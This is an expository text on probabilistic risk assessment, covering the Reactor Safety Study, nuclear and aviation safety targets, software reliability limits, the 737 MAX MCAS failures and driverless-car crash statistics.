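In the boiling-water reactor, ordinary shutdowns contributed more to the risk of a core melt than leaks did. Shutdowns happened about ten times a year, and the systems that remove heat afterwards failed in 1.6 of every million shutdowns, which gives about 1.6 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years. The overall core-melt frequency for both reactor types was about one in 20,000 reactor-years.

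Rasmussen's team then calculated the effects of radioactivity escaping the building under 140,000 combinations of release, weather and nearby population. They estimated that only one core meltdown in 170 would kill more than ten people soon afterwards, mostly because the concrete containment building would hold back the radioactivity or the molten fuel would sink into the ground beneath it.

### When the same cause disables both pumps

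The example's figure of one joint failure in a million demands assumes that the two pumps fail independently. If 10% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the pump room or a technician who sets both controls wrongly, then both pumps fail together from such causes in 0.1 × 1/1,000 of demands, or one in 10,000. Independent failures add less than one in a million, so the pair fails about a hundred times as often as calculated under independence.

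A third pump of the same kind would reduce the chance of all the pumps failing independently to one in a billion. But if the flood also reaches the third pump, all three still fail together once in 10,000 demands. The operator would do better to put the second pump in another room, or to buy one of a different design.

Rasmussen's team knew about common-cause failures, but had little data on them. For example, the team had to estimate how often three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to enter the core. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts, so if failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If all three failed in 1% of the cases in which one did, the figure would be one in a million. The team took these as its lower and upper bounds and used the square root of their product, one in a billion, as its estimate.

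In 1977 the Commission appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two bounds is 500 times higher, at about one in two million. The ordinary average is the right one for a decision because it gives the expected failure rate for someone who finds the two models equally plausible. Commission staff later estimated how often the whole shutdown system would fail, using a case in which a German reactor's system had turned out not to work, and got a figure four to five times the study's.

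A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 was a common-cause failure on a much larger scale. Human error started the fire, which burned through cables that served several safety systems. Some of those cables ran closer together than the rules allowed. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure-relief valves, and their only source of water was a pump that was too small and meant for another purpose. They improvised, repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

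The study appeared seven months later. It had not originally treated fire as a major cause of core melting, but after Browns Ferry it estimated that fires would melt a core about once in 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the rate from all other causes. Lewis and colleagues objected that the calculation assumed the last four valves could have failed at any random moment, when in fact they failed because their shared air tank ran empty. They said the same reasoning would give a car that goes 250 miles on one tank of petrol a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

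An event tree contains only the causes that somebody has thought of. Rasmussen's team conceded that it could not prove its list complete, but thought any omissions were unlikely to change the total much. Lewis's panel replied that no such list can ever be complete and that it was not convinced about fires, earthquakes and accidents that people start. The difficulty is greater for general-purpose AI, because its ways of failing are much harder to specify in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about attempts to adapt the method to AI.

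### Reporting the uncertainty

Most readers saw only the study's 12-page executive summary. The summary estimated that someone living near a reactor had a one in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, compared with one in 4,000 for car accidents and one in 2 million for lightning. It also estimated that an accident killing 1,000 people would happen about once in a million years across 100 plants, about as often as a meteorite would kill that many.

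The summary's graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident. For the worst accident it considered, the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated 3,300 such deaths. It also estimated up to 1,500 cancer deaths a year, mostly between 10 and 40 years after the accident, which would add up to about 45,000. Notes under the graphs gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five in either direction. In an official history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission admits that the summary presented its low probabilities "with an assurance that belied" this uncertainty. The Atomic Energy Commission's own regulatory staff had already expressed reservations about the method in their review of the draft, *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), which also has a section on the treatment of uncertainties.

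Lewis's panel could not tell whether the study's estimate was too high or too low. The analysts had left out some common-cause failures, which lowered the estimate. They had also given operators no credit for improvising as they did at Browns Ferry, and had often chosen cautious values, which raised it. But the panel was certain that the study's margin of error, a factor of five, was too small. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that Rasmussen's findings might be right but that nobody had a way to measure whether they were. The electricity companies' research institute was more confident, and its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's risk figures were at most four times too low, and probably too high.

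Understating uncertainty affects the decision even if the central estimate is fair. The study reported medians. Suppose that the median core melt rate is one in 20,000 reactor-years and that there is a 5% chance that the true rate is more than five times higher. Rasmussen's team used a distribution that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, which makes the expected rate about one in 12,000. If there is instead a 5% chance that the true rate is more than 30 times higher, the expected rate is about one in 2,400. The median is the same in both cases, but an operator who compares expected harm with expected benefit should count about five times as much harm in the second.

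The Commission accepted the panel's findings, and on 18 January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a new policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the "principal basis" of any regulatory decision. Staff could still use the probabilities to compare designs, and the Commission wanted them to use probabilistic risk assessment more widely where the data were good enough.

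Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor lost its normal feedwater supply, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified shutdowns after a disturbance, small leaks and human error as important kinds of failure. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings.

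The study was therefore more useful for ranking dangers than for estimating their total risk. Its most practical finding concerned two valves in series that kept high-pressure water out of pipes too weak to hold it. If one valve failed open, nobody would notice, and if the other then burst, coolant would escape outside the containment building. Rasmussen's team calculated that testing the valves separately each month would make this accident about 20 times less likely, an improvement worth making whether cores melted once in 20,000 reactor-years or once in 2,000. By 1978 operators had dealt with the problem at the affected reactors.

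### Choosing an acceptable accident rate

Rasmussen's team left it to "a broader segment of society" to decide how much nuclear risk was acceptable. The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer had already proposed a limit in 1967. His curve, described in the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, set the largest permissible release of radioactivity for an accident of any given probability.

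The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The 1975 study put the yearly chance of dying at one in 1,600 for accidents and about one in 590 for cancer, so the goals allow about one prompt death a year among 1.6 million people and one cancer death a year among 590,000. The 0.1% limit could not have been calculated, because it reflects a judgement that a new risk should be small compared with familiar ones.

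Calculating the risk to each neighbour requires assumptions about weather and evacuation, so regulators also use simpler targets for the plant itself: one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release of radioactivity in 100,000. The 1986 policy also proposed a stricter guideline of one large release in a million reactor-years. A plant that just meets the first target can meet the second if its containment prevents a large early release in nine out of ten core-damage accidents. Even if every such release killed one in 20 of the people within a mile, their yearly risk from a plant that just meets the second target would be one in 2 million, which is within the goal for prompt deaths.

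The American goals limit the risk to each neighbour without accounting for how many neighbours there are or how much land an accident would make uninhabitable. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused no immediate radiation deaths, so a regulator who counted only prompt deaths would record no harm, even though more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

British regulators use two limits on a person's yearly risk of death, and a duty that applies between them. The Health and Safety Executive set these out in 1988, in a document on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations, and revised them in 1992. A risk above one in 10,000 for a member of the public, or one in 1,000 for a worker, is intolerable in almost any circumstances. For the public near a new nuclear station, the Executive proposed a stricter limit of one in 100,000. A risk below about one in a million is broadly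 acceptable. Between the limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means making every improvement whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose a new safety system would reduce the chance of a £10 billion accident from three in 100,000 per year to one in 100,000 for the remaining 40 years of a plant's life. The system would prevent £8 million of expected damage (ignoring discounting). An operator that only weighed costs against benefits would buy it for £7 million and refuse it at £9 million. Under the British duty, the operator should still buy it at £9 million, because that price is hardly out of proportion to the benefit. At £200 million, the operator could refuse. The law does not fix a ratio of cost to benefit above which operators may refuse, so operators and inspectors have to argue about the cases in between.

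An American plant that meets the safety goals has no similar general duty to keep reducing the risk of accidents. The British approach requires more of operators, but it depends less on the accuracy of the estimated total risk, because an operator that wrongly believes its plant is well below the upper limit must still look for affordable improvements. Designers can begin this search before construction. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, part of the British safety submission for the EPR reactor, describes how designers used probabilistic studies to improve the reactor's systems and to check the design against its safety objectives.

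### Risk-informed decisions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes its current approach as "risk-informed", meaning that it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. In a risk-based system, decisions would rest on the calculated probability alone. The difference is easiest to see when an operator asks to change something at a licensed plant. The Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, covers these requests.

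| Calculated increase in core damage frequency | The Commission's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than one in a million reactor-years | Consider the request |
| Between one in a million and one in 100,000 | Consider the request if the plant's total is below one in 10,000 |
| More than one in 100,000 | Do not normally consider the request |

The thresholds for large early releases are a tenth as high. A request that passes these tests must also comply with existing regulations (unless the operator seeks an exemption), preserve safety margins and keep several layers of defence. Afterwards the operator must monitor the effect.

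The operator of the plant that loses grid power once every five years might ask to spend 14 days each year repairing a diesel generator instead of three. If the backup feedwater system is ten times as likely to fail during repairs, the sequence in the earlier table would cause core melts at a rate of 60 per million reactor-years instead of six, but only for 11 extra days a year. The yearly increase is 54 × 11/365, or about 1.6 per million reactor-years. This falls in the middle row, so the Commission would consider the request if the plant's total is low enough. The Commission's staff might still ask the operator to bring in a mobile generator or avoid the storm season.

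Comparing a plant's risk before and after a change is easier than estimating its total risk, because many errors affect both figures alike. If the analysts have misjudged the strength of the pressure vessel, that error cancels when they subtract one figure from the other, but any error about the part that changes remains. If the repair makes the backup system 50 times as likely to fail, the increase is nearly nine per million. Small requests can also add up. Ten increases of 0.9 per million would each fall in the top row, but together they come close to the point at which the Commission would normally refuse.

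The layers of defence are meant to protect against accidents that nobody has included in the tree. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"* (2000), a letter from its safety advisers, explains that regulators in the 1950s and 1960s knew they could not predict the consequences of accidents well. They therefore required plants both to prevent accidents and to limit the damage from any that happened. A containment building is useful whether a core melts because of a broken pipe, a fire or something the analysts never imagined.

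The same letter mentions that a critic of the industry's risk studies had to work from summaries because he could not get the studies themselves, and it includes a request that the Commission make them easier to obtain. Lewis's panel had made a similar criticism of the 1975 study, which was public but so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did better with the successor to that study, which covered five plants. It published a draft in 1989 and then submitted it to peer review. A certificate that rests on thousands of judgements about equipment and people deserves little confidence until someone with no stake in the result has checked those judgements.

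### What has happened since

American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, and Three Mile Island is the only water-cooled one whose core has melted. If the chance of a core melt is one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in that time is about 18%. If it is one in 2,000, the chance of at least one is about 86%, but the chance of no more than one is about 41%. We therefore cannot determine from half a century of operation which rate is closer to the truth.

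The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Apart from smaller accidents in early designs, they have had three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which melted five cores in total. Rasmussen's estimate was for American plants, but if it applied everywhere, we would expect one melted core so far. The chance of three or more independent accidents would be about 8%, which is unlucky but believable. The chance of five or more independent core melts would be about 0.4%, but this figure treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, when they happened in the same week and from the same cause.

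An earthquake cut off Fukushima's grid power, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of the diesel generators and much of the electrical equipment. The plant's defences had assumed a wave of about six metres. Crews could not restore grid power for more than a week. The event tree for a loss of grid power gives each of these failures its own small probability, but here two linked natural events caused them all. The 1975 study had dismissed large waves as a negligible risk because designers had to allow for the largest they could expect. But in 2008, three years before the accident, engineers at the company that ran Fukushima calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. The risk estimate needed revising, but the company's managers asked for further study instead of building defences, and nobody with the power to shut the reactors down acted on the calculation.

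In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to keep portable equipment, such as pumps and generators, that could cool the fuel after an extreme natural event. The order did not require anyone to estimate how often such events would happen. This is a sensible response to a risk analysis that omits some causes of accidents, because a portable pump stored on high ground helps against causes nobody has listed.

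"Core damage" means little for new reactor designs whose fuel is already liquid. In 2019 Congress told the Commission to write rules that would suit any technology. The version the Commission proposed in October 2024, known as Part 53, would have each applicant propose and justify its own measure of the plant's overall risk, and would not set the 1986 goals as fixed limits. This is reasonable for unfamiliar designs, but it gives the company seeking approval some say in the standard it has to meet.

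An executive order of May 2025 required the Commission to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months, and to decide each application to build and run a new reactor within 18 months. It also required the Commission to reconsider the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, which resembles the British duty. Faster decisions are valuable if a safe reactor would replace a dirtier power station, and 18 months may be enough for a design that regulators have already examined. But an unfamiliar design has no operating record to test its risk estimate against, so nearly all the assurance has to come from reviewers checking the analysis, which is the work a deadline is most likely to cut short.

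## Certifying airliners to one catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Unlike nuclear regulators, who set targets for a whole plant, aviation regulators set a limit of one occurrence in a billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour) for each way an aircraft's systems could cause a disaster. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, calls these catastrophic failure conditions, meaning ones that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft.

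### Dividing the risk into a hundred parts

Early airliners had to survive any single failure. As designers added more functions that an aircraft could not safely lose, the FAA worried that the accident rate would rise. It therefore began assigning probabilities to failures in 1982, according to its *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

When regulators set the limit, airliners had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new types to do no worse, so they allowed all of an aircraft's systems together to cause at most one catastrophic accident in 10 million hours. Engineers can't check that total until they have analysed every system, late in the design. Regulators therefore assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total, which is one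 in a billion hours. Less severe failures have looser limits.

| Class of failure | Worst effects | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

This risk budget lets the team designing the brakes work without knowing the rudder's failure rate. Engineers have since used the 10^-9 figure for other machines, including an AI braking system.

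In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) apply the limit to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, or about 100 million hours in total. A condition that just meets the limit has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in that time. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, we would expect about ten catastrophic accidents. We would expect fewer only if most conditions fell well below their limits.

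The total also depends on the assumed number of catastrophic conditions. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, all at the limit, would have one catastrophic accident per million hours from its systems alone, matching the old rate from all causes. Because each condition gets an equal share, an analyst can get ten times the allowance by describing one way of losing control as ten separate conditions.

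The union bound lets engineers add up the shares even if the conditions are not independent. Independence matters within each share, because engineers usually reach 10^-9 by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. Suppose an aircraft has two flight-control channels, either of which can fly it, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. On a one-hour flight, both fail with probability 10^-10 if they are independent. If 1% of failures have a common cause, as with the flooded pumps, both fail with probability 10^-7, which is 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and it does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable.

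A hidden failure can also push the risk over the limit. The 10^-10 figure is about right if the crew checks the second channel before every flight. But if mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed unnoticed averages 0.5%, and the chance of losing both channels rises to 5 × 10^-8 per hour, 50 times the limit. Since 2024, the FAA's rules have capped the probability of such a hidden failure at one in 1,000 when one more failure would be catastrophic.

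### Why software has no failure number

Software fails when it meets a situation that its designers got wrong, rather than by wearing out. Every copy fails the same way, so a second identical computer is no protection. Regulators give software a development assurance level instead of a failure rate, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that has no effect on safety. DO-178C, the current standard, sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. At level A, for example, testers must show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome.

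The committee that wrote the 1985 version of the standard looked for a way to estimate the probability of software errors, but concluded that no available method was trustworthy enough and left the probability out. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) confirms that Western regulators still require good practice for design faults, without requiring an estimate of their probability.

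An airliner's certificate may state that its flight controls fail less than once in a billion hours, but that figure covers only physical failures and assumes that the software has no catastrophic fault. Littlewood and Strigini object that if the 10^-9 figure comes from an analysis of what passengers should tolerate, it has to cover every cause of a crash, including bad design. That seems right, since a crash is just as deadly whatever its cause. But a regulator who required a number for software would have to say how anyone could demonstrate it.

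### A billion hours without a failure

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A computer that fails once in a billion hours would run for that long on average before its first failure. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes three times as long, with no failures. In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for one failure was 114 years.

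Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe. If she starts with no opinion and sees the software run for t hours without failing, she should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, she should put the chance of another billion at about one in a million. If she is much more confident than that, the extra confidence came from something other than the test.

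Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to one program's debugging record and estimated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers would need another long test to trust the repaired version.

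Some engineers hoped to run several versions of a program, each written by a different team, so that the others would outvote a faulty one. In experiments this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions failed independently, because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. Proofs of correctness apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real aircraft.

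With 10,000 computers, each simulating flight at ten times normal speed, a billion hours of testing takes about 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that such testing has become more feasible, but point out that there is then doubt about the simulator and the program that judges whether each result is correct. If the simulator leaves out a kind of sensor fault, a billion simulated hours won't test how the software handles it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reaches a similar result for tests that may not be independent of one another. However many of these tests the software passes, the assessor's confidence levels off below certainty. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also consider testing insufficient on its own.

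Designers can sometimes avoid needing such a low failure rate. The British nuclear industry's guidance assumed that safety software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it looks, so plants need other protection. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported even one in 10,000 for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor. The regulators accepted one in 1,000 instead, partly because the reactor also had a simpler backup system without software, for which engineers could make a stronger claim. Extensive testing later supported the one in 1,000 figure.

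### The reply from the safety record

Airliners with computerised flight controls have flown since the 1980s, and faulty software has very rarely caused a crash. Even if nobody can demonstrate the required reliability in advance, the certification process seems to produce it.

Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* gives a version of this reply that doesn't require a billion hours of testing. A new type enters service with only a few aircraft, so the regulator at first needs confidence only about the first six months or so. If those go well, they support a prediction for the next six months, when there are more aircraft. Suppose the development process makes us 90% sure that the software has no fault that could cause a crash, and we assume the worst about how often it fails if it does have one. Then, after any period without a failure, the chance of getting through another period of the same length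 is at least 97%, and the chance of getting through one ten times as long is at least 93%.

This explains how a regulator can reasonably let a new type fly, but a 3% chance that software causes a crash somewhere in the fleet falls far short of the official standard. The argument also needs evidence for the 90%. If we start with no opinion about a development process and it succeeds 20 times out of 20, the chance that it fails next time is still one in 22. That calculation assumes the next aircraft resembles the previous ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

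A long service record can't establish a rate of 10^-9 per hour either. If a family of airliners had flown 300 million hours without a crash caused by software, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of such crashes was below one in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit for a single condition. By then the manufacturer would have changed the software many times. Littlewood and Strigini complain that some people cite their argument to defend current practice, on the grounds that regulators can't be blamed for not demanding the impossible. They would rather regulators admitted how limited their confidence is and collected evidence on which practices work. Nobody records, for example, how often a property that engineers have "proved" about a program turns out to be false.

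### Doubt about the certificate itself

A passenger needs to know the risk after allowing for the chance that the certificate is wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk to a working group of computer scientists, gives an example. Suppose 90% of newly certified types have an accident rate of at most 10^-7 per flight, as certified, and the other 10% turn out to have a rate of 10^-2. Someone who boards a new type without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of up to

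0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × 10^-2 ≈ 10^-3,

or one in 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the types with wrong certificates. If the manufacturer did more analysis and reduced the certified rate to 10^-12, the passenger's risk would still be one in 1,000.

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the general formula. The risk is at most pq + (1 − p)Q, where p is the probability that the certificate is right, q is the certified failure rate, and Q is the highest possible rate if the certificate is wrong. With 99% confidence in a rate of 10^-9, and a rate of at most 10^-3 otherwise, this bound is about 10^-5, or 10,000 times the certified rate.

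Strigini chose his numbers as an illustration, and 10^-2 is surely too pessimistic for a modern airliner. A type that bad would probably crash within its first few hundred flights. The best-known recent example of a wrong certificate is the FAA's 2017 certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in roughly half a million flights, or about four times per million. If one new type in ten were that bad, the passenger's risk would be about one in 2 million, five times the certified rate. So the size of the problem depends on how often certificates are wrong and how wrong they are. Bishop and his colleagues want companies and regulators to find out. One possible source is the FAA's airworthiness directives, in which the agency orders airlines to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft it has already approved.

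Regulators already monitor new aircraft closely, as if certificates could be wrong, but they leave this doubt out of the official number. Bishop and colleagues suggest several reasons, including commercial and political pressure. Another is that people who accept a small probability of an accident are uneasy about being unsure of that probability.

### Backup claims and credit for safe flights

One of the two remedies Strigini suggests is a backup claim, a weaker statement that would hold even if the main claim were wrong, such as "the rate is at most one in 10,000 flights, because the pilots can fly the aircraft without this system". A backup claim would add nothing if the main claim were certain. Regulators like to see this extra material anyway, and Strigini thinks they are right to.

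The other remedy is to give credit for flights without surprises, counting near misses as well as accidents as surprises. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out how much credit is justified. Their assessor states only how confident she is in one claim, and they find the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that confidence. Before the system has been used, the most pessimistic belief is that it always fails if the claim is wrong. A few successes rule this out. After n successes, the most pessimistic belief is that the system fails about once in n uses if the claim is wrong, because a worse system would probably have failed already and a better one would do less harm. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. The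 most pessimistic estimate of its chance of failure per demand starts at about one in 95 and falls to about one in 1,700 after only 50 demands without a failure.

In the table, we apply their method to Strigini's example, with 90% confidence in a rate of 10^-7 per flight. In the last column, we also take as certain a backup claim that the rate is at most 10^-4.

| Flights so far without a surprise | Highest risk on the next flight, no backup claim | With the backup claim |
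|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2.0 million | 1 in 2.0 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 7.2 million | 1 in 7.2 million |

The backup claim is extremely valuable on the first flight, when there is no experience to rely on, and worthless after about 10,000 flights, when experience has already ruled out anything worse than it allows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, likewise find that evidence for even modest safety improves what one can claim in early operation. Strengthening the main claim from 10^-7 to 10^-9 would noticeably change only the bottom rows.

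With this method, the estimate can never fall below the rate in the main claim, however long the system runs, unless the assessor states further beliefs. She could state how confident she is in a lower rate, although Bishop and colleagues warn that experts are very poor at judging such extreme probabilities. Or she could give some probability to the system having no faults, which may be reasonable for a small and simple program.

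An unexpected failure should also reduce the credit a system gets for its record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the approach to records that include failures. The probability of future success that an assessor can guarantee falls with each failure and can reach zero, even for a system that has handled most of its past demands. A guarantee of zero means only that the evidence is too weak to rule out the worst case.

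### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At steep angles to the airflow, they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

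Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, not catastrophic. According to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about three seconds. It tested this in a simulator by reproducing the tail movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it, so its test pilots never faced the accompanying alarms. A congressional investigation later found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

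The classification mattered because if Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have forbidden a design that relied on one sensor. A major failure is allowed to happen once in 100,000 hours, so a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could have 30 unwanted activations a year and still comply. If one crew in 100 failed to cope, there would be a crash about every three years. During development Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change.

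On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit suggested switching off the tail's electric motor, and the crew did so and landed safely. The next day the same aircraft, with another crew, crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with such a failure, and Boeing began rewriting the software.

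In early December, the FAA estimated that without a software fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading again triggered MCAS on a MAX in Ethiopia, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people. That crew did switch off the motor, but could not move the tail back by hand at such high speed. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so.

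The FAA had to decide only whether to ground the aircraft for the months before the fix, whereas the estimate of fifteen crashes covered the fleet's whole life. If the finished fleet had 5,000 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, fifteen crashes would be one per 10,000 aircraft-years. Between the estimate and the second crash, the roughly 350 aircraft in service flew nearly 100 aircraft-years, so the estimate implied about a 1% chance of a crash in that time.

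The type's own record suggested a much higher risk. It had flown roughly 150 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash. At one crash per 150 aircraft-years, the chance of another in the next 100 aircraft-years would be about even if nothing changed. A rate based on a single crash is very uncertain, but even the lowest rate consistent with it at 95% confidence gives a chance of about 3%.

Whether to ground the fleet depends on which figure is closer to the truth. Suppose a crash kills 150 people and each death counts as a loss of $10 million, about what the Department of Transportation used at the time. A 1% chance of a crash is then an expected loss of $15 million, and a 50% chance is $750 million. If grounding an airliner costs $10,000 a day, grounding the fleet for 100 aircraft-years costs $365 million. Grounding is the better choice only if the chance of a crash is above about 24%, so continuing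 to fly was reasonable at 1% and wrong at 50%.

Most of the gap between the two figures came from an assumption about pilots. According to the chairman of the House transportation committee, which published the estimate in December 2019, the FAA had assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would follow its instructions and respond correctly within ten seconds. In Strigini's terms, the main claim about MCAS had failed and the FAA was relying on a backup claim. The only evidence from real flights was that one crew had coped, with help, and one had not. If crews failed only one time in 100, the chance of at least one failure in two flights would be 2%. Those crews had not received the new instructions, so the FAA had some reason to expect better results, but little evidence of how much better. It could have tested ordinary airline crews in a simulator with the full set of alarms before relying on their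 response.

The MAX returned to American service at the end of 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Also in 2020, Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document the pilot response times their safety assessments assume, which the FAA implemented through guidance in 2024.

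## Putting driverless cars on the road before their safety can be measured

An aircraft maker has to argue that its design is safe before the first passenger boards. Driverless cars already carry passengers in several American cities, although nobody has measured precisely how often they kill people. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much driving that measurement would take. American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles at the time. By the zero-failure formula, a developer needs

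3 / (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They drove these miles in commercial service rather than in tests.

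### Injuries compared with human drivers

Injuries are more common than deaths, so driverless cars can be compared with human drivers on injuries much sooner. For its comparison, Waymo uses police records of human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals don't include any uncertainty in the human figures.

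| Result of the crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| An airbag opens | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The human figures depend on how Waymo counts crashes. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries of any kind to allow for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be 74%. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is recorded as one crash but involves both drivers.

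Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes. In the 2026 data, Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes of this kind than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

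The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, checked Waymo's record using the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 64 crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 0.32 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

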